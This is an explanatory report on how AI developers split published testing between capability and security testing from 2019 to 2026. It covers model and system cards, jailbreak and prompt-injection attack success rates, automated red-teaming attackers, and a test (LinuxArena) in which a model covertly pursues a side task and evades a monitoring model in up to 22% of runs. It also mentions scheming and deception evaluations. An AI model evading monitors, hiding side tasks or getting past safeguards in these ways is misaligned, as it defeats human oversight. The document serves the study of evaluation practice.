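# How AI Developers Divide Their Testing Between Capability and Security, 2019 to 2026

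## What counts as capability testing and what counts as security testing

Companies that build large AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, test them before release and publish some of the results. Capability evaluation measures how well a model does useful work, such as writing software, solving mathematics problems or preparing an office report. Security testing, which researchers also call adversarial robustness evaluation, tests whether the model or its safeguards hold when someone tries to defeat them. The attacker may be a user who wants help the model should refuse, or a stranger who plants instructions in a web page the model will read.

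Since 2019, the documents in which AI developers report their testing have grown from cards of a page or two to 200 pages and more. Judging whether the balance between capability and security has shifted in that time requires first classifying the tests, because much of what developers publish is neither. They also test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, whether it answers harmful questions, and whether it misleads its user. Depending on how those tests are classified, the same document can show very little security testing or a great deal of it.

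### How the tests work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. The tester gives the model each task under stated conditions (which tools, how many attempts, how much time), marks each result against a known answer, an automatic check or a grader's rubric, and reports the average. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, and the score is the share on which judges find the AI's work at least as good as a human professional's. *Claude Fable 5.2*, the release page for a November 2026 model from Anthropic, a leading American developer, reports a score of 41.3%. Once the best models score close to the maximum, a benchmark no longer distinguishes between them and developers stop using it, so a test may disappear from a company's documents for that reason alone.

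A leaderboard ranks models by their scores. Some sort models by their benchmark averages, and others use Elo ratings, a method from chess. Judges compare two models' answers to the same task, and the winner gains points. On the usual scale, a model rated D points above another should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their contests. The choice of method can change the order. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work, Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 first of five models by rubric, with 66.1%, and another model fourth, with 61.2%. By Elo the other model leads, 1800 to 1785, although a 15-point gap corresponds to winning only about 52% of comparisons.

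In a red-team exercise, people or programs attack a model with a specific goal, see how it responds, and try again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model, with stricter safeguards in Fable than in Mythos) describes an automated version in which the attacker is a language model without the usual safety restrictions. The attacker can call the guarded model up to 400 times, learns when a safeguard has blocked it, and can rewind to an earlier point in the session to try another route. Each task has a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files, and a program checks whether the attacker reached it.

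Security testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. The rate means little without the number of tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Anthropic reports results from a benchmark of prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the model reads. For its earlier model Claude Opus 5, the success rate is 0.4% with one try and 4.8% with fifteen. Independent tries would have given about 5.8% with fifteen, so successful attacks are probably concentrated in a few weak spots.

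That benchmark is static, with 1,804 attacks from a fixed list. An adaptive attacker revises its attacks in response to the defence, which can change the results considerably. On the static list's coding tasks, the success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.3% with fifteen tries. An attack program from the security firm Gray Swan, trained on the test's own scenarios and given 200 tries at each, succeeded at least once in 31 of 40 coding scenarios. With an extra layer of detection switched on, that fell to 18. The scenarios and number of tries differ between the two tests, so comparing them doesn't exactly measure the effect of adaptation, but a low attack success rate applies only to the attacker tested.

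### Model cards and system cards

Developers publish many of these results in two kinds of document. One is the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) and presented at a conference in January 2019. They designed it as a one- or two-page record to accompany a trained model, with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Because a model can do well on average and badly for one group of people, they asked for results by age, sex, skin type and combinations of these. One of their two sample cards covers a program that detects smiles in photographs. When the program reported a smile, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

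None of the nine sections of a model card covers how well the model resists attacks. Mitchell and colleagues list "adversarial testing" and audits by outsiders as separate tools that could complement the card. They also concede that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it.

A system card covers the trained model and its safeguards, including the filters that screen requests and the standing instructions that a company adds to each conversation. Fakier's *System Cards Go Hard*, a post on the blog of the testing firm Promptfoo, tentatively traces the first one to the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 and adds that researchers at Meta used the term earlier. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, collects its cards on a web page called *Deployment safety*. OpenAI says the page is meant to share how deployed models perform in evaluations, which risks the company measures and what it does to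 improve.

A model's safety scores can differ when it is tested as part of a product. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1, the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests through the bare programming interface and to 99.53% in the company's chat product, where standing instructions apply. Much testing still covers only the model. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 safety-related evaluations and found that most ignored the wider setting in which people use the system.

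### Five classes of test

Capability evaluations measure performance on useful tasks. The Remote Labor Index is one.

Dangerous-capability evaluations serve a safety purpose by measuring a model's ability to contribute to serious harm, such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions that combine text and images. Experts average 0.221 on it, and Anthropic reports a score of 0.58 for Claude Mythos 5.1.

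A harmlessness test measures how a model answers plainly harmful or sensitive requests when nobody tries to trick it. The 94.67% above comes from such a test, which uses single prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and a grader who decides whether each response helped with the harm. Anthropic pairs it with sensitive but legitimate questions to check whether the model refuses too much.

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as intended of its own accord, such as whether it deceives people or exceeds its instructions, while a capability test measures what it can do when asked. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for reporting the context of AI evaluations, similarly lists capability and propensity, or what a model tends to do, as different types of evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an alignment simulation with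 more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Security tests check whether a model can withstand an attacker. In one OpenAI test, automated attackers try to jailbreak the model, which means getting it to give help it should refuse. They do this over several turns of conversation and adjust their strategy to the model's answers. If the attackers are allowed n attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all n.

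In the industry, "security" also commonly means protecting company networks and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). OpenAI, for example, describes encrypting saved copies of Astra and tightening access to them. This report does not count such work as security testing because it keeps intruders out of the company but does not test how a model or its safeguards behave under attack.

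### The sorting rule and its hard cases

The rest of this report classifies each test by what it measures and records its purpose separately. Purpose alone would not distinguish most of the classes, since four of the five normally serve safety in some sense.

Section headings are not a reliable guide either. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined documentation for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found 947 different section names. The paper's own scoring scheme also mixes security with other topics. It gives 25 of its 100 points to "Safety Evaluation", which covers refusals, deception, hallucinations and bias as well as jailbreaks, adversarial robustness and red teaming. The items that plainly concern an attacker are worth 7 of those 25 points. Cyber risk is under another heading, "Critical Risk",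 with biological weapons and child safety.

Hacking benchmarks cause the most confusion. Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, is a dangerous-capability evaluation because it measures how well a model can attack, not how well it resists attack. It is often classified as a security test because its subject is computer security. Anyone who groups benchmarks, as Stanford University's annual AI Index does, has to decide which category such tests belong in.

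Anthropic's chapter on cyber risk has to be split among three categories. The hacking tests at the start measure dangerous capability. In one of them, Mythos 5.1, with safeguards off, built a working exploit for the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials. The coverage tests that follow check whether the filters catch harmful requests and allow defensive work. These belong with harmlessness because nobody is trying to fool the filters. Only the last part, in which human testers and automated attackers try to get past the safeguards, is security testing.

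A refusal test that runs over a long conversation is a security test only if the user is trying to defeat the model. In some of Anthropic's tests the simulated user is an attacker, with a written persona, objectives and tactics, who steers the model towards a harmful outcome and gradually reveals the deception. In a conversation about self-harm, the simulated user may simply be in distress. The model can still fail by missing the signs or giving harmful detail, but the test then measures harmlessness. Anthropic presents both kinds under one heading for multi-turn testing. If a developer does not count them separately, the security share can only be given as a range that excludes these tests at the low end and includes them at the high end.

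A biology test can be either kind. The Virology Capabilities Test is a capability test because it measures knowledge. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts also covers biology, but it is a security test because it measures whether the model's training to refuse holds up against adversarial prompts. The set-up often shows which kind of test it is. Anthropic took several of its biology capability scores from an early version of the model with the harmlessness training removed, because refusals would have lowered the scores. A security test needs at least the safeguard under attack to be in place.

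A test's name may also not show which class it belongs to. "DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion", in the same card, is a dangerous-capability evaluation, although its name suggests an attack on a safeguard. The safeguard is the screening done by companies that make DNA to order, and the test measures whether the model can design fragments that get past it and still assemble into a virus. Red teaming is a method that can serve more than one class of testing. The "expert red teaming", in which specialists develop a weapons scenario with an unrestricted model and rate its help from 0 to 4, is also a dangerous-capability evaluation.

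LinuxArena, which Anthropic places in its alignment chapter, is harder to classify. The model attempts a covert side task while a second model monitors it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded unnoticed in up to 22% of runs. The test includes an attacker and a safeguard, but the attacker is the model under evaluation and the success rate measures its skill at evasion, so under the rule it counts as a dangerous capability test. If a developer kept the attacking model fixed and compared monitors, the same setup would be a security test.

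The rule is weakest at separating capability tests from dangerous-capability tests. Both measure ability, and sometimes they differ only in the developer's purpose. For example, a developer can list a test of protein design under a model's scientific achievements and a test of predicting how viral shells assemble under its weapons risks, though the skills overlap. This uncertainty matters little when separating tests of ability from tests of resistance to attack, because neither kind is security testing.

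### What the rule does to the numbers

Suppose a developer publishes a document of exactly 100 pages. The figures are invented.

| Material | Pages | Security, narrow count | Security, broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous capability | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Harmlessness | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Alignment | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Security | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Introduction, training data, appendices | 15 | 0 | 0 |
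| Total | 100 | 5 (5%) | 40 (40%) |

In the same document, the ratio of capability pages to security pages is nine to one under the narrow count and 45 to 40 under the broad count.

The choice can also reverse a trend. If the next edition added 20 pages on alignment and was otherwise identical, for a total of 120, the narrow share would fall from 5% to about 4%, while the broad share would rise from 40% to 50%. The five classes therefore need separate counts, and any figure for "security" or "safety" needs a list of what it includes.

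### Four measures of effort

Even with the classes settled, there are several things to count: pages, the number of tests, people and their hours, and computing and money.

Anyone can count the pages in a published document, but page counts are a crude measure, since a large chart can fill a page and months of work can fit in a paragraph. The number of tests is usually available too, but it depends on what counts as one test. The prompt-injection benchmark in Anthropic's card can be counted as one test, 37 scenarios, or 1,804 attacks.

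Hours are a closer measure of effort, but developers report them only occasionally. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests. For another outside firm, 10a Labs, it reports more than 6,700 prompts but no hours. Anthropic says most of its evaluations were in-house, so figures for outside firms cover the smaller part of the work.

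The most direct way to compare a capability team with a security team would be by their computing and money, but public documents rarely report either. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outside bodies, and found that 7 specified the evaluators' resources, including access to the model, computing and time. Of 21 governance frameworks, including laws and company policies, only 2 required or recommended such disclosure.

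For most documents and most years, the only available measures are the number of pages and the number of tests listed. The reported share of a class of test is the fraction of pages or listed tests devoted to it. This share is only a proxy for effort, because an automated attacker that sends thousands of requests overnight may take up a single paragraph, the same space as one person's afternoon of work.

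## Four views of where the testing effort goes

People who study AI developers' public documents disagree about where the testing effort goes. Some think the industry still reports mainly what its models can do. Others disagree because most of the material in the newest system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI concerns safety. A narrower reading of those cards is that testing for dangerous capabilities and alignment grew while testing against attackers remained a small part. Still others doubt that published documents can show effort at all.

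The claim that capability dominates and the doubt about the documents both have named defenders. No author appears to argue outright that safety now fills most of the leading companies' documents or that attack testing stayed small, so these two views are best treated as interpretations of the evidence.

### Capability results still dominate what the industry reports

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, describes the imbalance most clearly. Almost every leading developer reports results on the same few capability benchmarks, but the chapter's table of safety and responsible-AI benchmarks is mostly blank. The AI Index reported the same gap in 2024 and 2025. The chapter's main concern is comparison. When developers all report the same coding test, a buyer can rank the models, an outsider can check the results, and anyone can follow progress from year to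 year. Safety has no equivalent set of shared tests. Independent ranking sites don't fill the gap, because most of their tests also measure reasoning, coding, mathematics or work with images.

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) reach a similar conclusion from launch announcements in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*. None of the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 2025 dealt with safety, bias or prompt injection. Baack et al. argue that developers pick benchmarks to tell a story of progress, and that benchmarks are now "marketing tools as much as they serve a scientific process".

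Commercial motives may explain the pattern. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that developers' reporting on bias, privacy, environmental impact and similar effects was sparse and, in some areas, declining, even at companies that had once reported in detail. An interviewee at a commercial developer said that companies often run such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". On this account, companies run capability tests because those tests help sell the product, and they need a separate reason to run any other test.

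The evidence is weaker for security than for safety in general. Reuel and colleagues' seven categories do not include resistance to attack, and the Stanford table has only a few security benchmarks among tests of bias, factual accuracy and manipulation. Stanford HAI also acknowledges that blank entries do not prove neglect, since developers run internal evaluations and red-team exercises but rarely report them in a comparable form. The claim that developers treat security as an extra is therefore well supported for announcements and shared benchmarks, but it is an inference when applied to the work itself.

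### At the leading companies, safety tests fill most of the document

System cards look very different from launch announcements. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists seven areas of evaluation: its Responsible Scaling Policy (the company's rules on catastrophic risk), cyber, safeguards and harmlessness, agentic safety, alignment, model welfare (the model's own apparent wellbeing) and capabilities. Capabilities come last and take up about 40 pages, compared with about 125 for the chapters on risk and safety. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5.5, three weeks later, begins with the same first four areas. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), goes through the November card in the same order.

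OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra makes seven points about the launch. The first is that Astra reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, which led OpenAI to strengthen its protections. The others cover jailbreaks, alignment, monitoring of the model in use, whether misbehaviour can still be detected in the model's written reasoning, prompt injection and conduct in browsers and workplaces, and responses to high-risk requests. For jailbreaks, OpenAI describes internal and external testing, repeat tests with attacks that worked in the past, and new rounds of automated red teaming. The overview shows how many kinds of safety test OpenAI considers worth reporting for a single launch, but not how the company balances safety and capability, since a page with that title would naturally contain little besides safety.

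Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and argues that the system card has changed from a description of a model into a public justification for releasing it. That is another reason to expect these documents to focus on safety. To justify a release, a company has to show which dangers it measured, which safeguards it added and what risk remains, and coding scores help little with that.

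The same argument limits what the page counts can show. If a card exists to justify a release, it will contain a lot of safety material no matter how the company divides its testing, and the company can publish capability results elsewhere. For example, Anthropic's launch post *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) begins with performance and covers safety and alignment only after coding, cybersecurity and science.

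### Testing for dangerous capabilities and alignment grew, while attack testing stayed small

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user, for example by browsing the web), comes closest to this reading. It describes the leading companies' safety work as focused on existential and alignment risks, with system cards that cover catastrophic risk, autonomy and misuse. But the documented security incidents are concentrated in browser agents and involve prompt injection. These findings suggest that companies report more on harms that are still largely hypothetical than on prompt injection, which is already happening.

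Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 fits this reading. It spends about 13 pages on resistance to attack, in one passage on cyber safeguards and another on prompt injection, and nearly 50 on alignment alone. Counting some of the long-conversation tests as security would add only a few pages. Reuel and colleagues found that reporting on bias declined at Anthropic and other developers, which also suggests that safety material grew only in some areas.

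OpenAI's overview fits less well. Jailbreak resistance is the second of its seven points, and prompt injection appears in the sixth. Its account of Astra also shows how capability testing can create a need for security testing. Once the company had measured a dangerous level of hacking ability, it needed stronger safeguards against misuse, and someone has to attack a safeguard to find out whether it works. Growth in dangerous-capability testing might therefore lead to more security testing, perhaps after a delay.

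Coverage of attack testing can also grow quickly while its share of a card stays small. Suppose a developer's card had 2 pages on attack testing out of 50, and a later card has 13 out of 210. The number of pages has grown more than sixfold, but the share has risen only from 4% to about 6%. Showing that coverage has stagnated therefore requires evidence from several years, not just a small share in one card.

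### Published documents cannot show effort

Samadi argues that the evidence that matters most for a release decision often stays inside the company. For the public, the company condenses its internal results into labels and scorecards, ties them to a policy it wrote itself, adds selected tables and outside assessments, and presents the release as acceptable. A longer card is not necessarily better, because "length can create its own opacity".

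*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes what each party in the AI market can see. Only the developer sees its internal red-team results, its user data and its commercial figures. Buyers rely on published scores, news coverage and their own experience. Regulators have public leaderboards, technical reports, audits and incident reports. Most outsiders could not distinguish a company that ran ten red-team exercises and published the results of one from a company that ran only one. Dave and colleagues assumed this division of information for a simulation and did not measure it, but it is hard to dispute.

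Researchers who count published tests accept much of this. Baack and colleagues call the highlighted benchmarks a curated subset unlikely to match what developers run internally. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and classed 68% as internal. It warns that the visible network of outside evaluators includes only what they and their funders disclose. Some material is published outside the system cards, such as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which sets out the company's case on catastrophic risk and has a section on what it redacts.

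Selective publication does not make the documents useless, though. Let E_s and E_c be a company's effort on security and capability testing, and let d_s and d_c be the number of pages it publishes per unit of each. Then

pages on security / pages on capability = (d_s / d_c) × (E_s / E_c).

An outsider sees only the left-hand side. But if d_s / d_c stays the same from year to year, the effort ratio doubles whenever the page ratio does, even if the outsider doesn't know the starting level. A sceptic about trends therefore has to show that the company's publishing habits changed, not just that they are selective. A change is plausible. For example, a new disclosure rule could raise d_s without any additional tests.

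### Which views can be true together

Capability can dominate what the industry reports while safety fills most of the leading companies' system cards, because the two claims describe different sets of companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* links 7 of its 30 agents to system cards on catastrophic risk, autonomy and misuse, and most of the 30 came with no information on safety evaluation. Sellers of business software tended to define safety as legal compliance and data security. An average across such a group will resemble the Stanford table regardless of what Anthropic and OpenAI publish. One of Reuel and colleagues' interviewees made a similar distinction, saying that sensitive content is evaluated very intensively, especially at those two companies.

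The two claims are also based on different documents. Baack and colleagues excluded model cards from their count, and they note that developers usually reserve safety issues for those cards. The same company can therefore appear to focus mostly on capability in its launch post and on safety in its system card.

Two people can agree on every page count for Anthropic's September card even if one says that safety fills most of it and the other says that attack testing is a small part of it, because the first uses the broad count and the second uses the narrow one. They disagree about facts only if one of them also claims that attack testing hasn't grown.

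Someone who doubts the documents can still accept any of these claims as a description of what companies publish. The doubt conflicts with the claims when they are extended to how much work the companies did.

### Where they disagree

Five points remain in dispute.

**How to classify dangerous-capability tests.** Stanford HAI lists SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, as a capability benchmark. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists a hard subset of the same test among one company's dangerous-capability evaluations. Stanford HAI counts Cybench, a hacking benchmark, as a measure of security. The classification doesn't change the share of attack testing, but it does change the shares of safety and capability. No finding can settle how to define these tests, though how companies use the results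 is relevant. If high scores regularly lead to stronger safeguards or restricted releases, it is reasonable to count the tests as safety work, which supports the view that safety fills most of the leading companies' documents. If companies use the scores mainly as selling points, the tests belong with capability, and capability's share rises even at those companies.

If Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers report expanding their safety testing as Anthropic and OpenAI have, the change is industry-wide. If they still publish benchmark tables and short cards, capability testing dominates in most of the industry, and only a few companies publish safety-heavy documents. The answer may also depend on whether one counts companies or users, since a few companies may serve a large share of users.

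If hours, staff or computing budgets rise and fall with page counts, all three claims about the balance become more credible as claims about effort. If a company's security budget tripled while its pages on security stayed level, the sceptics would be right about that company.

**Whether more testing improves security.** OpenAI says that intensive automated red teaming for GPT-5.6 uncovered universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, and helped it improve its safeguards. On the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a gain that OpenAI links to new training techniques. Stanford HAI reports that jailbreaks lowered safety performance in every model tested. If the fixes hold against new attackers, attack testing's small share of the effort is a real shortfall, and the view that it lags becomes the most important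 of the four. If new attackers get through as easily as before, more pages on attack testing would document effort that gave little protection, which favours the sceptics about documents.

If marketing decides how developers divide their testing, capability results should appear everywhere and security results mainly where customers ask for them, as the Stanford and Baack findings suggest. If laws and company policies decide it, growth should be concentrated in the kinds of test the rules name and should follow the dates of those rules. That pattern would support the view that dangerous-capability and alignment testing grew most, but it would also support the sceptics, because a rule can change what a company publishes without changing what it tests. If incidents decide it, tests of prompt injection should have multiplied after the attacks on browser agents, which would make it harder to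 defend the claim that attack testing stayed small.

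## Release documents from 2019 to 2024: when security testing appeared

In 2019 OpenAI published a long analysis of how people might misuse its language model GPT-2, but did not test whether the model could withstand an attacker. By December 2024 the company listed resistance to jailbreaks among the safety evaluations of its model o1. In the years between, developers added toxicity benchmarks and then red teaming by outside experts. Later still, OpenAI named prompt injection as a target for its testers, for a product that searches the web.

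### Misuse, bias and toxicity, 2019 to 2021

GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 and released the smallest of four versions, but held back the largest for nine months. It feared people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI and four partner organisations studied the risks during the delay.

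OpenAI sorted potential abusers into three tiers by skill and resources: people with few skills who are curious or ideologically motivated, programmers who could build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-sponsored hackers. It monitored online communities and found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse and little sign that these people had the skills for it. It acknowledged that the well-funded groups were much harder to observe.

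The partners mostly measured what GPT-2 could do for someone who wanted to misuse it. At Cornell University, Kreps and McCain showed readers hand-picked fake news stories, and readers found those from the second-smallest version of the model credible about 66% of the time. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist material and found that its output followed each ideology fairly consistently. Under the sorting rule, both studies are dangerous-capability evaluations.

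Solaiman and colleagues described the attack now called a jailbreak. They recalled Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had manipulated into posting offensive messages, and warned that GPT-2 was "at higher risk of malicious prompts and context forcing". But OpenAI had not trained GPT-2 to refuse anything, so there was no safeguard for a malicious prompt to bypass.

The safeguard OpenAI did test was a set of detectors, programs separate from the model that distinguish GPT-2's text from human writing. A simple detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. When OpenAI limited GPT-2 to the 40 most likely candidates for each word, accuracy rose to 97% and 93%. OpenAI then retrained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, as an adversary might, and left the detector unchanged. Accuracy dropped to 76%. A stronger detector later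 reached about 95% against the largest version. OpenAI published the code but acknowledged that adversaries could use it to evade detection.

The Amazon test counts as security testing because it tested a safeguard against someone trying to defeat it. The adversary was crude, and Solaiman and colleagues noted that detection research often assumed a limited adversary.

By 2019 academic researchers had spent several years studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier err. The closest counterpart to this research in the GPT-2 report is the detector test. The model card template of the same year treated adversarial testing as a separate tool, so a developer who followed it had no reason to include such testing in a release document.

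OpenAI's next large model, GPT-3, followed a similar pattern. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced it, has a section on broader impacts that covers deliberate misuse, bias and energy use. OpenAI wrote that it focused on harms to encourage others to study and reduce them.

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its model Gopher, gave more space to toxicity measurements. Performance results run from page 7 to 13, and the analysis of toxicity and bias runs from page 13 to 17. A toxicity benchmark measures how often a model produces abusive text, so it counts as a harmlessness test.

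Other researchers soon attacked Gopher and published the results separately. In February 2022 Perez and colleagues used one language model to write test questions for another. According to *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023), a survey of threats and defences, the team used the method to check whether Gopher repeated passages from its training data and suggested it for measuring bias towards 31 groups. Later that year Ganguli and colleagues had people attack models of several sizes and types, and found clear failures throughout. Anyone who counts only release documents would miss both studies and date attack testing of language models too late.

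### Outside experts and the first jailbreak examples, 2022 and 2023

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) dates the company's use of outside testers to the 2022 launch of its image generator, DALL-E 2. In the 2023 GPT-4 system card, OpenAI cited its DALL-E 2 document as an example of having outside experts attack a model in their own fields. The earliest date for expert red teaming in this series of releases is therefore April 2022, the date of the DALL-E 2 document.

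Red teaming was still informal. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) draws on 28 interviews with people who deliberately provoked language models into bad output. The researchers interviewed hobbyists and people with many different job titles because formal red teams barely existed at the time. Practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) named the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 as the turning point for concern about AI safety.

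OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes a system card, is much more detailed about testing. The model finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts the same month. More than 50 took part, from fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, law and education. The company says it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before the launch. It dates its internal adversarial testing of the launch version to 10 March 2023, four days before release. The outside experts had worked with earlier versions.

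Much of the experts' work tested for dangerous capabilities rather than security. In one exercise, they asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines questions about weapons, and found that GPT-4 sometimes shortened the research by several hours. Others tried using GPT-4 to build working attacks from software flaws, which it did poorly, or to draft phishing emails, which it did well when given background on the target. OpenAI often discussed such risks using an early version of the model with minimal safeguards.

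The system card covers jailbreaks briefly. OpenAI paid people to try to get around the launch version's intended behaviour and trained the model on the results. OpenAI reports that this improved robustness but did not fully solve the problem. One page shows example jailbreaks without success rates. One example uses an adversarial system message, a hostile version of the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour.

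OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. On a standard toxicity benchmark, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI describes the prompts behind the first figure as challenging, so some may have tried to trick the model, but it doesn't report results for those separately. The figures therefore show how much harmlessness improved, but not how much harder the model had become to jailbreak.

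The report is unusual in naming the people who did each kind of testing. Its credits list about 60 OpenAI employees as adversarial testers, and a little over 30 people under capability evaluations and coding evaluations combined. By head count, attack testing involved more people than capability testing, although the report spends far more pages on capability than on jailbreaks. The credits don't show how many hours each person worked. Many of the adversarial testers are also credited for other work, such as product or policy, and some may have contributed only an afternoon.

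OpenAI also noted that its use of the term "red teaming" differed from the traditional use in cybersecurity, and said it was looking for clearer terms, partly to avoid false assurance. It acknowledged that its experts mostly had higher education or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably affected the risks they looked for.

Four months later, *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open language model, reported a much larger number of red teamers, over 350, including employees, contract workers and staff from outside vendors. They found that they could usually overcome early versions' reluctance to answer by distracting them with odd or very specific requests. Meta repeated the exercises over several months to measure how robust each new version was. It also tracked what percentage of the prompts that worked in one round failed on the next version.

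That percentage is an early security metric. It has the limits of any static test, but Meta partly addressed them by running new rounds of testing as well as replaying old prompts.

Meta's count of 350 testers and OpenAI's count of 50 aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's covers only outside experts. Adding the employees listed in OpenAI's credits would bring its total to more than 110. Both companies also counted people who tested for things other than resistance to attack. Meta's testers, for example, checked whether the model could help produce weapons.

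### From head counts to jailbreak scores, 2024

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) covers a model that can listen and speak. More than 100 outside red-teamers tested it from early March to late June 2024, and OpenAI was still testing the programming interface when it published the card in August. The red-teamers spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, a much broader group than tested GPT-4.

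The work had four phases, with 10, 30, 65 and 65 people. These add up to 170, so if the total was only a little over 100, many people took part in more than one phase. In the first phase, testers used an early version still in development. Safeguards were first included in the second, and in the last phase testers used the iPhone app as a customer would. OpenAI asked them to explore what the model could do, look for new risks and stress-test the safeguards. Only the last task is security testing, and the card doesn't break down the testers' time by task.

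Speech was difficult to test for safety because most existing tests were in text. Rauh and colleagues also found few safety evaluations for anything other than text. OpenAI used a speech generator to convert its text tests to audio. GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers in 95% of cases on the text tests and 93% on the audio versions. The company warned that synthetic voices might not represent real users, whose recordings contain background noise, other speakers and different tones of voice.

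OpenAI reports anecdotal evidence that safety behaviour weakened when the audio was poor, noisy or echoing, or when someone interrupted the model. An attacker could cause any of these conditions on purpose. But OpenAI gives no failure rate for them, and the card's chapter on risks gives no success rate for jailbreaks either.

Dangerous-capability tests, by contrast, came with detailed scores. OpenAI gave GPT-4o 172 tasks from hacking competitions, with ten attempts at each. The model solved 19% of the tasks at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. The company also surveyed more than 3,800 people to test political persuasion by voice. METR, an outside organisation that tests how well AI models work autonomously, ran 86 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Apollo Research tested for abilities a model would need to scheme against its overseers.

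Of OpenAI's system cards for GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1, the *o1 system card* (2024), dated 5 December, is the first to list jailbreak robustness as a separate evaluation. Its other safety evaluations cover harmfulness, hallucinations and bias, and the results of outside red teaming follow. OpenAI says the o1 models, which are trained to reason at length before they answer, made substantial gains on its hardest jailbreak tests.

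OpenAI ran those safety evaluations on the release version of o1. Outside red-teaming and the dangerous-capability tests used a nearly final version, and OpenAI judged the later changes too small to affect the dangerous-capability results. The US and UK AI safety institutes also tested a version of o1 before release, but the card does not include their results.

A jailbreak score also depends on how the tester defines success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) presents a benchmark of forbidden requests with an automated grader. The researchers found that earlier automated graders greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, because they often gave credit to willing but useless answers. Such answers are common because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable. StrongREJECT's grader checks whether the answer contains useful information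 about the forbidden request. If a developer switches to a stricter grader like this one, its reported attack success rate can fall even though the model is no safer. OpenAI later adopted the benchmark, along with jailbreaks collected by its human red-teamers. It reports that its next reasoning model, o3, performed about as well as o1 on these tests.

Other developers' 2024 documents vary widely. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviews what companies reported about dangerous capabilities. A pre-mitigation test runs a model without safeguards to estimate what an attacker could do after bypassing them. A post-mitigation test runs the model with its safeguards to check whether it refuses. Since new jailbreaks keep appearing, even a good post-mitigation result gives only a lower bound on the possible harm.

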